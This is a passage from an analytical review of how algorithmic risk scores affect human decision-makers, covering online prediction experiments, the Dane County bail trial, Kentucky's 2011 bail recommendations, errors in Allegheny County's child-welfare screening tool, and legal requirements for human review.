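The score influenced people most when they saw it with the profile, and least when they had already answered. That fits anchoring, but the form of the answer also changed. People can change a number without changing a yes-or-no answer, just as the doctors' risk estimates moved while their choice of treatment stayed the same. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) raises the question of whether researchers can infer people's yes-or-no predictions from their probability estimates. Until they can, an influence of 0.61 can't be compared directly with a 7.6% rate of changed answers.

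The stated accuracy may have contributed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues repeated the 68% figure with every prediction and suggest that participants may have read it as a hint not to take the program seriously. Vaccaro's participants saw no accuracy figure, only a description of COMPAS as risk-assessment software that uses machine learning. None of these experiments varied only the stated accuracy, so its effect is uncertain.

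Weak incentives for accuracy are a less promising explanation. Vaccaro offered a bonus for accurate predictions, and her participants still failed to gain from the real scores. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, bonuses for accuracy did not detectably increase people's use of advice, but bonuses for agreeing with the advice did. A court that makes judges justify every departure from a score may also increase agreement, whether or not that agreement is warranted.

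Mistakes were also harder to detect in these experiments than in the mock verdicts, where a wrong estimate contradicted the testimonies. A defendant with a low score who later commits a crime may have looked low-risk to any careful reader, and participants had almost no chance of spotting him. In Green and Chen's experiments, participants saw the facts the tool had used, plus race and gender. With so little to add, they usually did best by copying the tool, and a procedure that made them study the profile more closely had limited room to improve their forecasts.

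### What members of the public can show about judges

Judges read police reports and hear lawyers' arguments, which give them some information the tool never receives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by making better use of such details. Details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, misled other judges. An experiment that provides only seven facts per defendant leaves out both the useful and the misleading details.

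Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that members of the public are better subjects for an experiment than judges, because judges differ in their experience, local practices and familiarity with risk tools. This is not very persuasive, because random assignment would balance those differences between groups of judges if enough took part, though finding enough of them is the harder problem.

Green and Chen make a better case for experiments with the public. They cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people, and they propose these experiments as an early check, before a court adopts a tool and exposes defendants to it. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. Judges can therefore react strongly to a score,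 at least in simulated cases, though the experiment couldn't show whether the score changed their estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

Experiments with the public can thus reveal a problem worth looking for in court, but they can't show how large it will be there. Online workers know that nobody will go to jail because of their answers. Judges may fear releasing someone who commits a serious crime, and they may use the same tool for years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies of real courts, including the randomised trial in Dane County, and find at most modest effects on decisions, with judges often overriding the tool. Their review covers research up to 2025, but its laboratory evidence on how people use advice about reoffending still relies on the experiments of 2019.

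## The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk assessment in real bail decisions instead of online forecasts. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received a printed assessment in about half of eligible cases. In the other half, staff calculated the same assessment but did not print it. The researchers could therefore check how often officials' decisions matched recommendations they had not seen. RisCanvi's agreement rate does not allow this comparison.

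### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula that Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop from past cases. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use the PSA statewide.

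The formula assesses what the defendant might do if released before the case ends. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime.

A separate Decision Making Framework combines these with other considerations, such as the type of charge, local policy and available resources, to recommend conditions of release. Each jurisdiction can have its own framework, and the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

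### Randomisation by case number

People who are still in jail after an arrest in Dane County go before a court commissioner, usually within about two days. The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, and the legal procedure for refusing bail is so burdensome that nobody seems to use it. A commissioner who wants to keep someone in jail therefore sets a high cash bail. Each hearing lasts three to seven minutes, and a commissioner holds 20 to 40 in an afternoon.

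According to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, court staff calculated the PSA in every eligible case. If the case number was even, they printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for the commissioner and both lawyers. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. The average new-crime score was 3.59 in cases with a printout and 3.56 in cases without one, which confirms that staff scored both groups and that the groups were alike.

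The researchers planned to follow defendants for two years and record missed court dates, new crimes, new violent crimes and days in jail. In January 2020 the county began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced this change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

Randomisation was important because the county was also shortening the wait for a first hearing, cutting back on routine drug tests and starting to send text reminders of court dates. A before-and-after comparison could have credited the PSA with the effects of those changes. The research organisation MDRC met this problem when it evaluated a wider set of reforms. Its *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most changes in release conditions happened before anyone had completed the PSA report,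 so seeing the report could have had only a small effect on judges.

The trial did not test whether the timing of the score affects the official's decision. The commissioner had usually read the charges and the police affidavit before the hearing, and then looked at them again together with the printout. He could form his own view before seeing the printout, but nobody asked him to state it. The printout could also influence him through the lawyers, because he often asked them to explain why their requests differed from its recommendation.

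The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing during the trial in which the printout may have decided the outcome. The defendant was accused of punching a woman and taking her phone when she called 911, and he had missed a court date. The presiding official said it was a close call, then ordered a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", though he might have ordered the same bond without it.

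### Effects on bail and later conduct

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first year of cases. They used only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 hearings. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
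| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All these differences could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues conclude that the printout had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

The researchers also report tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. In the raw counts, the share of women with signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Neither change is statistically significant, and the data included only 400 women. The researchers' fuller analysis estimates which defendants would have offended under each bail decision, assuming that the data include everything relevant that the commissioner knew. He also had the police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, so the researchers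 checked how much their results depended on that assumption. The 2024 summary of the final results does not mention a difference between the sexes.

Greiner and colleagues looked at the same year but included repeat arrests, for a total of 2,262 hearings. They too found no significant overall difference in signature bonds (68.9% with the printout and 71.1% without). But when they separated the cases by score, they found that showing the commissioner the printout increased signature bonds for defendants with a new-crime score of 2 and reduced them for those with scores of 4, 5 or 6.

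Greiner and colleagues also report that the printout roughly halved the variation in bail amounts, which would suggest more consistent treatment. This result is fragile because most defendants paid nothing and the highest bail was $1 million, so a few extreme cases largely determine the result. Two additional $1 million bails in the group without printouts would account for the whole difference. The test they used is also unreliable for such skewed data.

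Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the results for the full trial. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Their example is defendants with a new-crime score of 5:

| Decision | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

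A change of 13 percentage points matters to the people affected, although the effect may well have been smaller at other scores. The printout had no significant effect on missed court dates, new crimes, violent crimes, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of defendants committed a new crime in cases with a printout, and 27% in cases without one.

### Agreement with recommendations nobody saw

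*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts needed to measure the printout's influence. It uses slightly updated data on the same 1,891 first-arrest cases and reduces the framework's recommendations to either signature bond or cash bail.

| Recommendation | Decision | Withheld | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
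| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

The commissioner's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when he could see it and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when he couldn't. Showing him the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

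Most of the agreement in cases with a printout would therefore have occurred without it, so it did not come from the commissioner simply following the printout. Chance explains only part of the agreement. If the commissioner's choices had been unrelated to the framework's recommendations, the two would have agreed in about 57% of cases, given how often the framework recommended cash bail and how often the commissioner imposed it. The commissioner and the formula presumably relied on many of the same facts.

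The influence looks larger as a share of the decisions that could change. The printout reduced disagreement from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of nearly a fifth. This is close to the 20% drop among the online participants who predicted first and then saw a program's forecast.

The same counts explain why Imai and colleagues found so little overall effect. When the framework recommended a signature bond, showing the recommendation lowered the cash bail rate from 14.9% to 11.4%. When it recommended cash bail, showing the recommendation raised the rate from 43.3% to 51.6%. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate went from 25.2% to 25.6%. A court that checked only whether a tool had made its judges harsher or more lenient on average would have missed both changes.

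Some of the 5.6 points may reflect new information rather than anchoring. The staff who prepared the assessments searched more databases than the commissioner did, and he sometimes learned from the printout about pending cases that the prosecutor had missed.

### Whether the printout improved decisions

If the printout gave the commissioner useful information, he should have made fewer mistakes with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake as giving a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses court, or imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second kind of mistake, because nobody knows what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it.

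They can still compare the two groups. Because case numbers determined who got a printout, the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both. If more of those people get signature bonds in one group, correspondingly fewer of them must get cash bail.

A rough version of the calculation is possible with Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes:

| Share of all cases | No printout | Printout |
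|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the printout, the first type of mistake fell by 1.1 percentage points. Successful signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about the same amount. In total, mistakes fell by a little under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues' own estimates, which adjust for facts about each case, also show no significant change for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

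They describe those estimates as relatively precise, but the printout could have improved accuracy only slightly. It raised agreement by 5.6 points, so even if every additional agreement had corrected a mistake, mistakes would have fallen by only about 5.6 points. A smaller, more realistic benefit would be hard to detect with fewer than 2,000 cases. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the commissioner was right to move towards the recommendations, but it doesn't show that he gave them too much weight either.

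The analysis also assumes that the printout affected defendants' conduct only through the bail decision, which may not be quite true. When a commissioner referred someone for supervision, pretrial staff normally used the framework's recommended level in cases with a printout and their own judgement in cases without one. Differences in supervision could have affected who got into trouble.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if the framework had made the decisions alone. The trial never allowed this, so they can calculate only a range of possible results. They still conclude that the framework would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the commissioner did, whether or not the commissioner had the printout. For violent crime, the framework's total rate of mistakes would also have been significantly higher. They report that a large language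 model would also have done worse than the commissioner.

The result for violent crime mostly reflects how strict the framework was. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25%. Only about 6% of defendants later committed a violent crime, so anyone who uses cash bail more often will probably make more mistakes by this measure. Giving everyone a signature bond would have been wrong about 6% of the time, less often than either the framework or the commissioner. A more lenient framework based on the same scores might have done much better.

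### Why defendants' conduct did not change

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why there was no effect on crime or missed court dates. The first is that the PSA distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

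Similar tools have moderate predictive power elsewhere. On a common measure of how well a tool distinguishes people who offend from people who don't, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA.

The second explanation is that even a large change in bail would have almost no effect on defendants' conduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court under a more lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. Among defendants with a score of 5, the printout moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If cash bail would deter 5% of those 13, the printout would change the behaviour of fewer than one defendant in 100.

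This estimate also raises a problem for the accuracy results. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only what defendants would do on a signature bond. It therefore counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if the person would also have offended after posting bail. For the other 95% of defendants, the decision counted as correct would not have prevented an offense.

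### Why decisions changed so little

One likely reason the printout had only a modest effect on the commissioner is that he already agreed with most of the recommendations. He told the researchers that the PSA used most of the facts he considered important. But when he wasn't shown the recommendations, his decisions differed from about 30% of them, and showing them removed less than a fifth of that disagreement, so the overlap is only part of the explanation.

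Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the great majority of the hearings, said he started with the missed-court score and the facts behind it, then checked for pending cases and looked at the new-crime score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and less to the framework. He doubted that its recommendations rested on evidence and suspected they came from a debate about community standards that participants had too little time to prepare for.

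An official can be influenced by a score while ignoring the recommendation based on it. How often Hanson agreed with the framework may therefore understate how much the printout affected him. The effect of the violence flag is also hard to interpret. Greiner and colleagues found that flagged defendants got 15% fewer signature bonds when Hanson saw the printout, but these defendants probably also had long records, and he may have been reacting to those.

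Hanson was enthusiastic about the tool as a whole and believed that it improved his decisions, but his confidence is not good evidence that it did. When a researcher asked how he would react if the tool had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished".

The comparison may also underestimate the printout's influence because what Hanson learned in some cases could affect his decisions in others. He said that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing its result in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the tool influenced both groups and the difference between them shrank. Green and Chen's online participants also seem to have learned from a tool's earlier scores. Using only each person's first hearing excludes cases where Hanson could remember that person's previous printout, but it doesn't prevent him from learning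 how the formula works.

Carry-over can't have been complete, since the 13-point difference for defendants with a score of 5 comes from the full trial. Hanson also said he usually couldn't be sure of his guesses, because the staff had more information. Comparing the early months with the later ones would help, because carry-over should make the difference between the groups shrink over time. A trial that assigned some commissioners to work without the PSA throughout would avoid the problem, but it would need many more commissioners than Dane County had.

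The small number of decision-makers limits how far the result applies to other courts, though it doesn't explain why the effect was small. One commissioner heard most of the cases, so the 5.6-point result largely reflects how he used this particular tool. The four-point margin of error accounts for the number of cases but not for differences between judges.

Judges elsewhere differ a great deal in how often they follow a risk assessment tool's recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release a defendant less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the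 charge than the tool did. Half of the variation between judges was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about them. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the recommendations more often, courts could release more people without endangering the public. That is plausible, but their percentages don't show how much the tool influenced judges. A lenient judge will release most of the people a tool recommends releasing, even without looking at its output. In Dane County, the commissioner, without seeing the recommendation, gave a signature bond to 85% of the defendants for whom the framework recommended one. By RAND's measure, he would have been among the judges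 who followed the tool most.

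## Kentucky and Allegheny County

The Dane County printout gave the commissioner risk scores and a recommendation together, so the trial couldn't show which influenced him. In Kentucky, judges already had risk scores when a 2011 law attached a recommendation to most of the scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed child-welfare staff wrong scores for some families, while the families' records stayed correct. Nobody planned either change as an experiment, but each let researchers compare similar cases in which the tool's output differed.

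### A recommendation added to an existing score

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In 2011 the formula consisted of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

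Within a day after an arrested person arrived at the jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the number of points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to pay to get out.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who still wanted money bail had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

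Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the legislature recommended release without money bail far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted such release in only 32%. The cut-off was the legislature's political choice and did not follow from the formula. To match judges' existing habits, the legislature would have had to stop recommending release at a score of 3 instead of 13.

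Albright analysed more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the questions and points stayed the same. She left out offences for which the law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that would have changed the mix of defendants. Relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half.

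### Cases on either side of the cut-off

A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but after the law only the one with 13 got a recommendation. At that cut-off, the rate of release without money bail jumped by 12.7 percentage points. We can't attribute the whole jump to the recommendation, because the risk label also changed from high to moderate there. Defendants just above the cut-off were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.

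Both of those differences existed before the law, when nobody got a recommendation, and the jump was then 6.5 points. Albright subtracts the earlier jump from the later one:

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got release without money bail, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

The law also made officers mention the risk level on every call, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the level in cases where they previously would not have. To find out how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges respond to the label equally whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).

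This limits how much the label can explain. If the label caused all of the 6.5-point jump before the law, and judges used it in 80% of cases, its full effect was 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. The law extended that effect to the other 20% of cases, adding at most 1.6 points. The recommendation itself then accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

This range leaves out chance, so it is not a margin of error. The earlier jump is based on less than three months of data, and the 80% comes from a two-point difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) put the increase near the cut-off at 50%. Her December 2025 CV lists the paper as "revise and resubmit", so a journal had not yet accepted it.

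The main finding is more convincing because of a simpler check, in which Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. A judge can see without a formula that someone with a minor charge and no record is low-risk. Release without money bail still rose in this group by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, so new information about the defendants is unlikely to explain the change.

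### Effects on incarceration

Megan Stevenson studied the law before Albright did. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), she and Jennifer Doleac conclude that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. They also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. It adds that judges who appear to ignore recommendations have undercut the limited success of such tools.

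These findings conflict with Albright's less than they seem to. A change in bail decisions does not necessarily lower the jail population much, because some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. The effect may also have weakened after her data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment, the tool used in Dane County.

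### Cover for a judge who releases someone

Albright explains the judges' response in terms of blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake, but people rarely find out when a judge sets money bail unnecessarily.

In her model, the judge compares the expected cost of each decision:

cost of release without money bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

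cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing him

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime or missing court if released, and the judge would feel the resulting blame as a burden of 10. Release without payment then has an expected burden of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which the judge counts as a burden of 3, so its expected burden is 1.5. The judge sets money bail. Then the legislature recommends release for defendants like this one. If he does either, the judge can point to the recommendation, so the burden of blame falls to 6 and the expected burden of release falls to 1.2. The judge now releases him without payment, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20%.

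Albright offers anecdotes in support. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man with low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. In New York, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The Milwaukee case is closer to Kentucky's, since a judge whom the law forces to release someone doesn't need protection from blame.

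Albright's data rule out one rival explanation, that a recommendation works only by telling the judge how risky the defendant is. Judges mostly knew the risk level already, so if that were the only effect, the law would have changed almost nothing. But she did not test her explanation against anchoring, which also predicts a change. A judge who hears that the law recommends release may start to think of reasons for it, just as the German lawyers found incriminating words easier to sort after a high sentencing demand.

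Effort may also explain the results, because judges now had to give a reason, even if only a short one, for setting money bail. They may also have thought that elected lawmakers were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for the paper attributes the results only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame.

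Albright (2024) also found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than White defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants followed the recommendations less. She suggests that a recommendation protects judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places. That may be true, but those judges could have differed from their colleagues in many other ways.

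### Telling blame from anchoring

The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by changing the order. If a recommendation anchors judges, having them decide before they hear it should weaken its influence. If it protects them from blame, it will protect them just as well when it arrives late. Several observations could separate the two:

| Observation | If judges anchor | If judges want cover |
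|---|---|---|
| The judge states a private decision before hearing the recommendation | Less influence on the final decision | About the same influence |
| Nobody but the judge ever learns of the recommendation | About the same influence | Little or no influence |
| The judge gives a confidential estimate of the risk | The estimate moves | The estimate stays put |
| The judge knows that the recommendation is random | Some influence | No influence |
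| An election is close | No particular change | More influence |

The test in the top row is imperfect because a judge who ignores a late recommendation may simply be reluctant to revise a decision. Keeping the recommendation secret would be a better test, since it would remove the cover it gives the judge without changing when the judge sees it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges in competitive partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Anchoring shouldn't grow stronger as an election approaches, so public scrutiny matters. However, a judge who wants to look tough might detain more high-risk defendants at election time even without a tool. Recommendations to release would better distinguish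 the two motives, because a judge looking for cover from criticism should follow those more closely too, while a judge trying to look tough would follow them less.

Kentucky's figures don't settle the matter. In Albright's model, cover from blame is worth more to a judge when the defendant is riskier. In the example above, it is worth 0.8 for a defendant with a 20% risk, but would be worth only 0.2 for one with a 5% risk. Yet release rates rose by about 15 percentage points among defendants with a score of 0 and by about 10 among those with a score of 13. The model can fit this pattern if more of the decisions about low-risk defendants were close calls, but it isn't what one would expect from blame alone.

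The judges who seldom followed the recommendation don't settle it either. Some may have paid little attention to advice they heard in nine cases out of ten, which would weaken any anchoring effect. Others may have expected the public to blame them for a released defendant's crimes whatever the legislature recommended.

### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

Kentucky's formula would have given judges the same risk level without the law. In Allegheny County, the score was sometimes wrong, so researchers can check whether experienced staff noticed.

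Allegheny County's call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. They have the caller's account and a database with hundreds of facts about the people involved, such as earlier contact with child welfare services and criminal history. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool is meant to help when the call is vague or inconclusive.

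For each child, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and a second estimates the chance of another call to the hotline. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If a placement score reaches 18, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

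The fault occurred because some database queries wrongly returned zero when the tool looked up a family's records. The tool could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the screeners had seen. They used calls from January 2015 to December 2017, covering 19 months before the tool and 17 months with it. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and cases without a score, which left 11,802 calls involving 27,575 records of children.

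### What the screeners did

The tool changed which families the screeners investigated, but they still investigated about 45% of cases, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had staff for. Where the recalculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% with it.

The screeners did not follow the scores blindly, as the investigation rates after August 2016 show:

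| Cases | Investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, recalculated score the same or lower | about 30% |

The 66% includes the cases with a mistaken label, so the rate for correctly labelled cases must have been higher. The gap between how screeners treated mistaken and correct labels was therefore wider than the nine percentage points between 57% and 66%.

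They were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated under-scored cases about twice as often as the rest. But except at the top of the scale, they investigated over-scored cases about as often as correctly scored cases with the same displayed score. In automation bias terms, they avoided many omission errors but showed less sign of avoiding commission errors.

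The nature of the fault may partly explain this. When the tool missed a family's history, the screener could still find it in the database, but to catch a score that was too high, the screener had to notice that something alarming was absent. Screeners may also fear overlooking a child in danger more than causing an unnecessary visit. In Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence for a crime, judges erred the other way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

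Social workers' findings from their visits to the families suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% with it.

The researchers also checked whether screeners overrode the tool more for some families than for others. Investigation rates for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children. The rates did not depend on neighbourhood poverty. In Kentucky, by contrast, the same recommendation helped White defendants more.

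### Why the screeners could catch errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the screeners' working conditions, but they talked to county staff and suggest several reasons for the result. The most important is that the screeners could still see the original records. The tool might count a family's earlier contact with child welfare services as zero, but the screener could open the database and read about it. Online participants who predicted reoffending in Broward County had no second source, because their profiles mostly repeated the information the tool used.

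The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. This matters for any employer or court because every year more of its staff will have worked only with a tool. The recruiting experiments did not find that experience reliably protected recruiters, but they measured experience by years in the job, not by whether people had learned the task without software.

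Screeners had to consider the score alongside what the caller had said, any recent investigation of the family, and the county's resources. A screener who thinks a score is accurate can still have good reason not to investigate. Departing from the score is therefore normal, and an override doesn't prove that the screener spotted a mistake in it.

The tool displayed only a number, without the facts behind it, and it is less clear whether that helped. If the screen had listed "earlier contacts: 0" for a family the screener knew well, screeners might have noticed the fault sooner. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

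### Full deference or anchoring

Someone who fully deferred to the tool would treat all cases with the same displayed score alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues set out to test whether the Allegheny screeners did this, and the screeners did not. Anchoring is a weaker effect and harder to rule out. Suppose screeners would investigate 60% of one type of case with no score, 50% with a score that was too low, and 70% with a score that was too high. They would often override the tool and catch many of its errors, but the score would still shift their investigation rate by ten percentage points in either direction.

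To detect that pull, researchers have to hold the true risk constant and check whether decisions change with the displayed score. One of the researchers' analyses comes close to this. They grouped all the cases that should have received the mandatory label by displayed score. Screeners investigated about the same share of cases in every group, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Taken at face value, this is evidence against both anchoring and full deference, at least for high-risk cases with low scores.

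But if the displayed score made no difference in these cases, it is hard to see why screeners began to investigate more of them when the tool arrived (71%, up from 58%), including those with low displayed scores. Perhaps the tool prompted screeners to read every family's records more carefully. Or perhaps the under-scored cases were more alarming to begin with, because the fault did not affect cases at random.

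The recalculated scores may also reflect facts the screeners did not have. A family's records change as a case develops, for example when a different adult becomes the suspected perpetrator, and the researchers used the later records. If investigations uncovered facts that raised the recalculated scores, the tool would appear to have under-scored those cases at the start, which would exaggerate the screeners' success at catching scores that were too low. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

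By contrast, screeners investigated most cases with scores that were too high about as often as cases that really had that level of risk. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would an inability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Screeners investigated 57% of the families mistakenly labeled mandatory, a lower rate than for correct labels, but nobody knows what share they would have investigated without the label. If that share is also 57%, the label had no effect, but if it is 45%, the label led to needless investigations of about one in eight of these families.

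De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial of wrong scores would be unethical with real children. But a county could randomise when screeners see correct scores. Half the screeners would record a provisional decision after the call and before the score appears. This would mislead nobody, and it would show whether seeing the score early changes screeners' final decisions when both groups end up with the same information.

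## Warnings, responsibility notices and explanations as safeguards

Allegheny County's screeners caught many wrong scores because they could open a family's original records. An employer or court that wants its reviewers to check a tool this carefully can warn them that the tool makes mistakes, remind them that they are responsible for the decision, or show them an explanation of the tool's output. In the experiments on hiring, bail and parole below, these measures sometimes made people more cautious or got them to open more pages, but there is little sign that they improved decisions.

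### What the law requires of the reviewer

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard an appeal by Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the vendor calculated them. The court let judges go on using the scores, but *State v. Loomis* requires a written warning alongside them. It covers five points:

- The vendor keeps its method secret.
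- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that stand independently of the score.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Check the box!* that a passive click of approval does not satisfy this rule and that a person has to assess the case actively. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"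 on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the result.

The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a match percentage in hiring. It would then matter a great deal how strongly recruiters rely on the percentage, which can't be determined from how often they agree with the tool.

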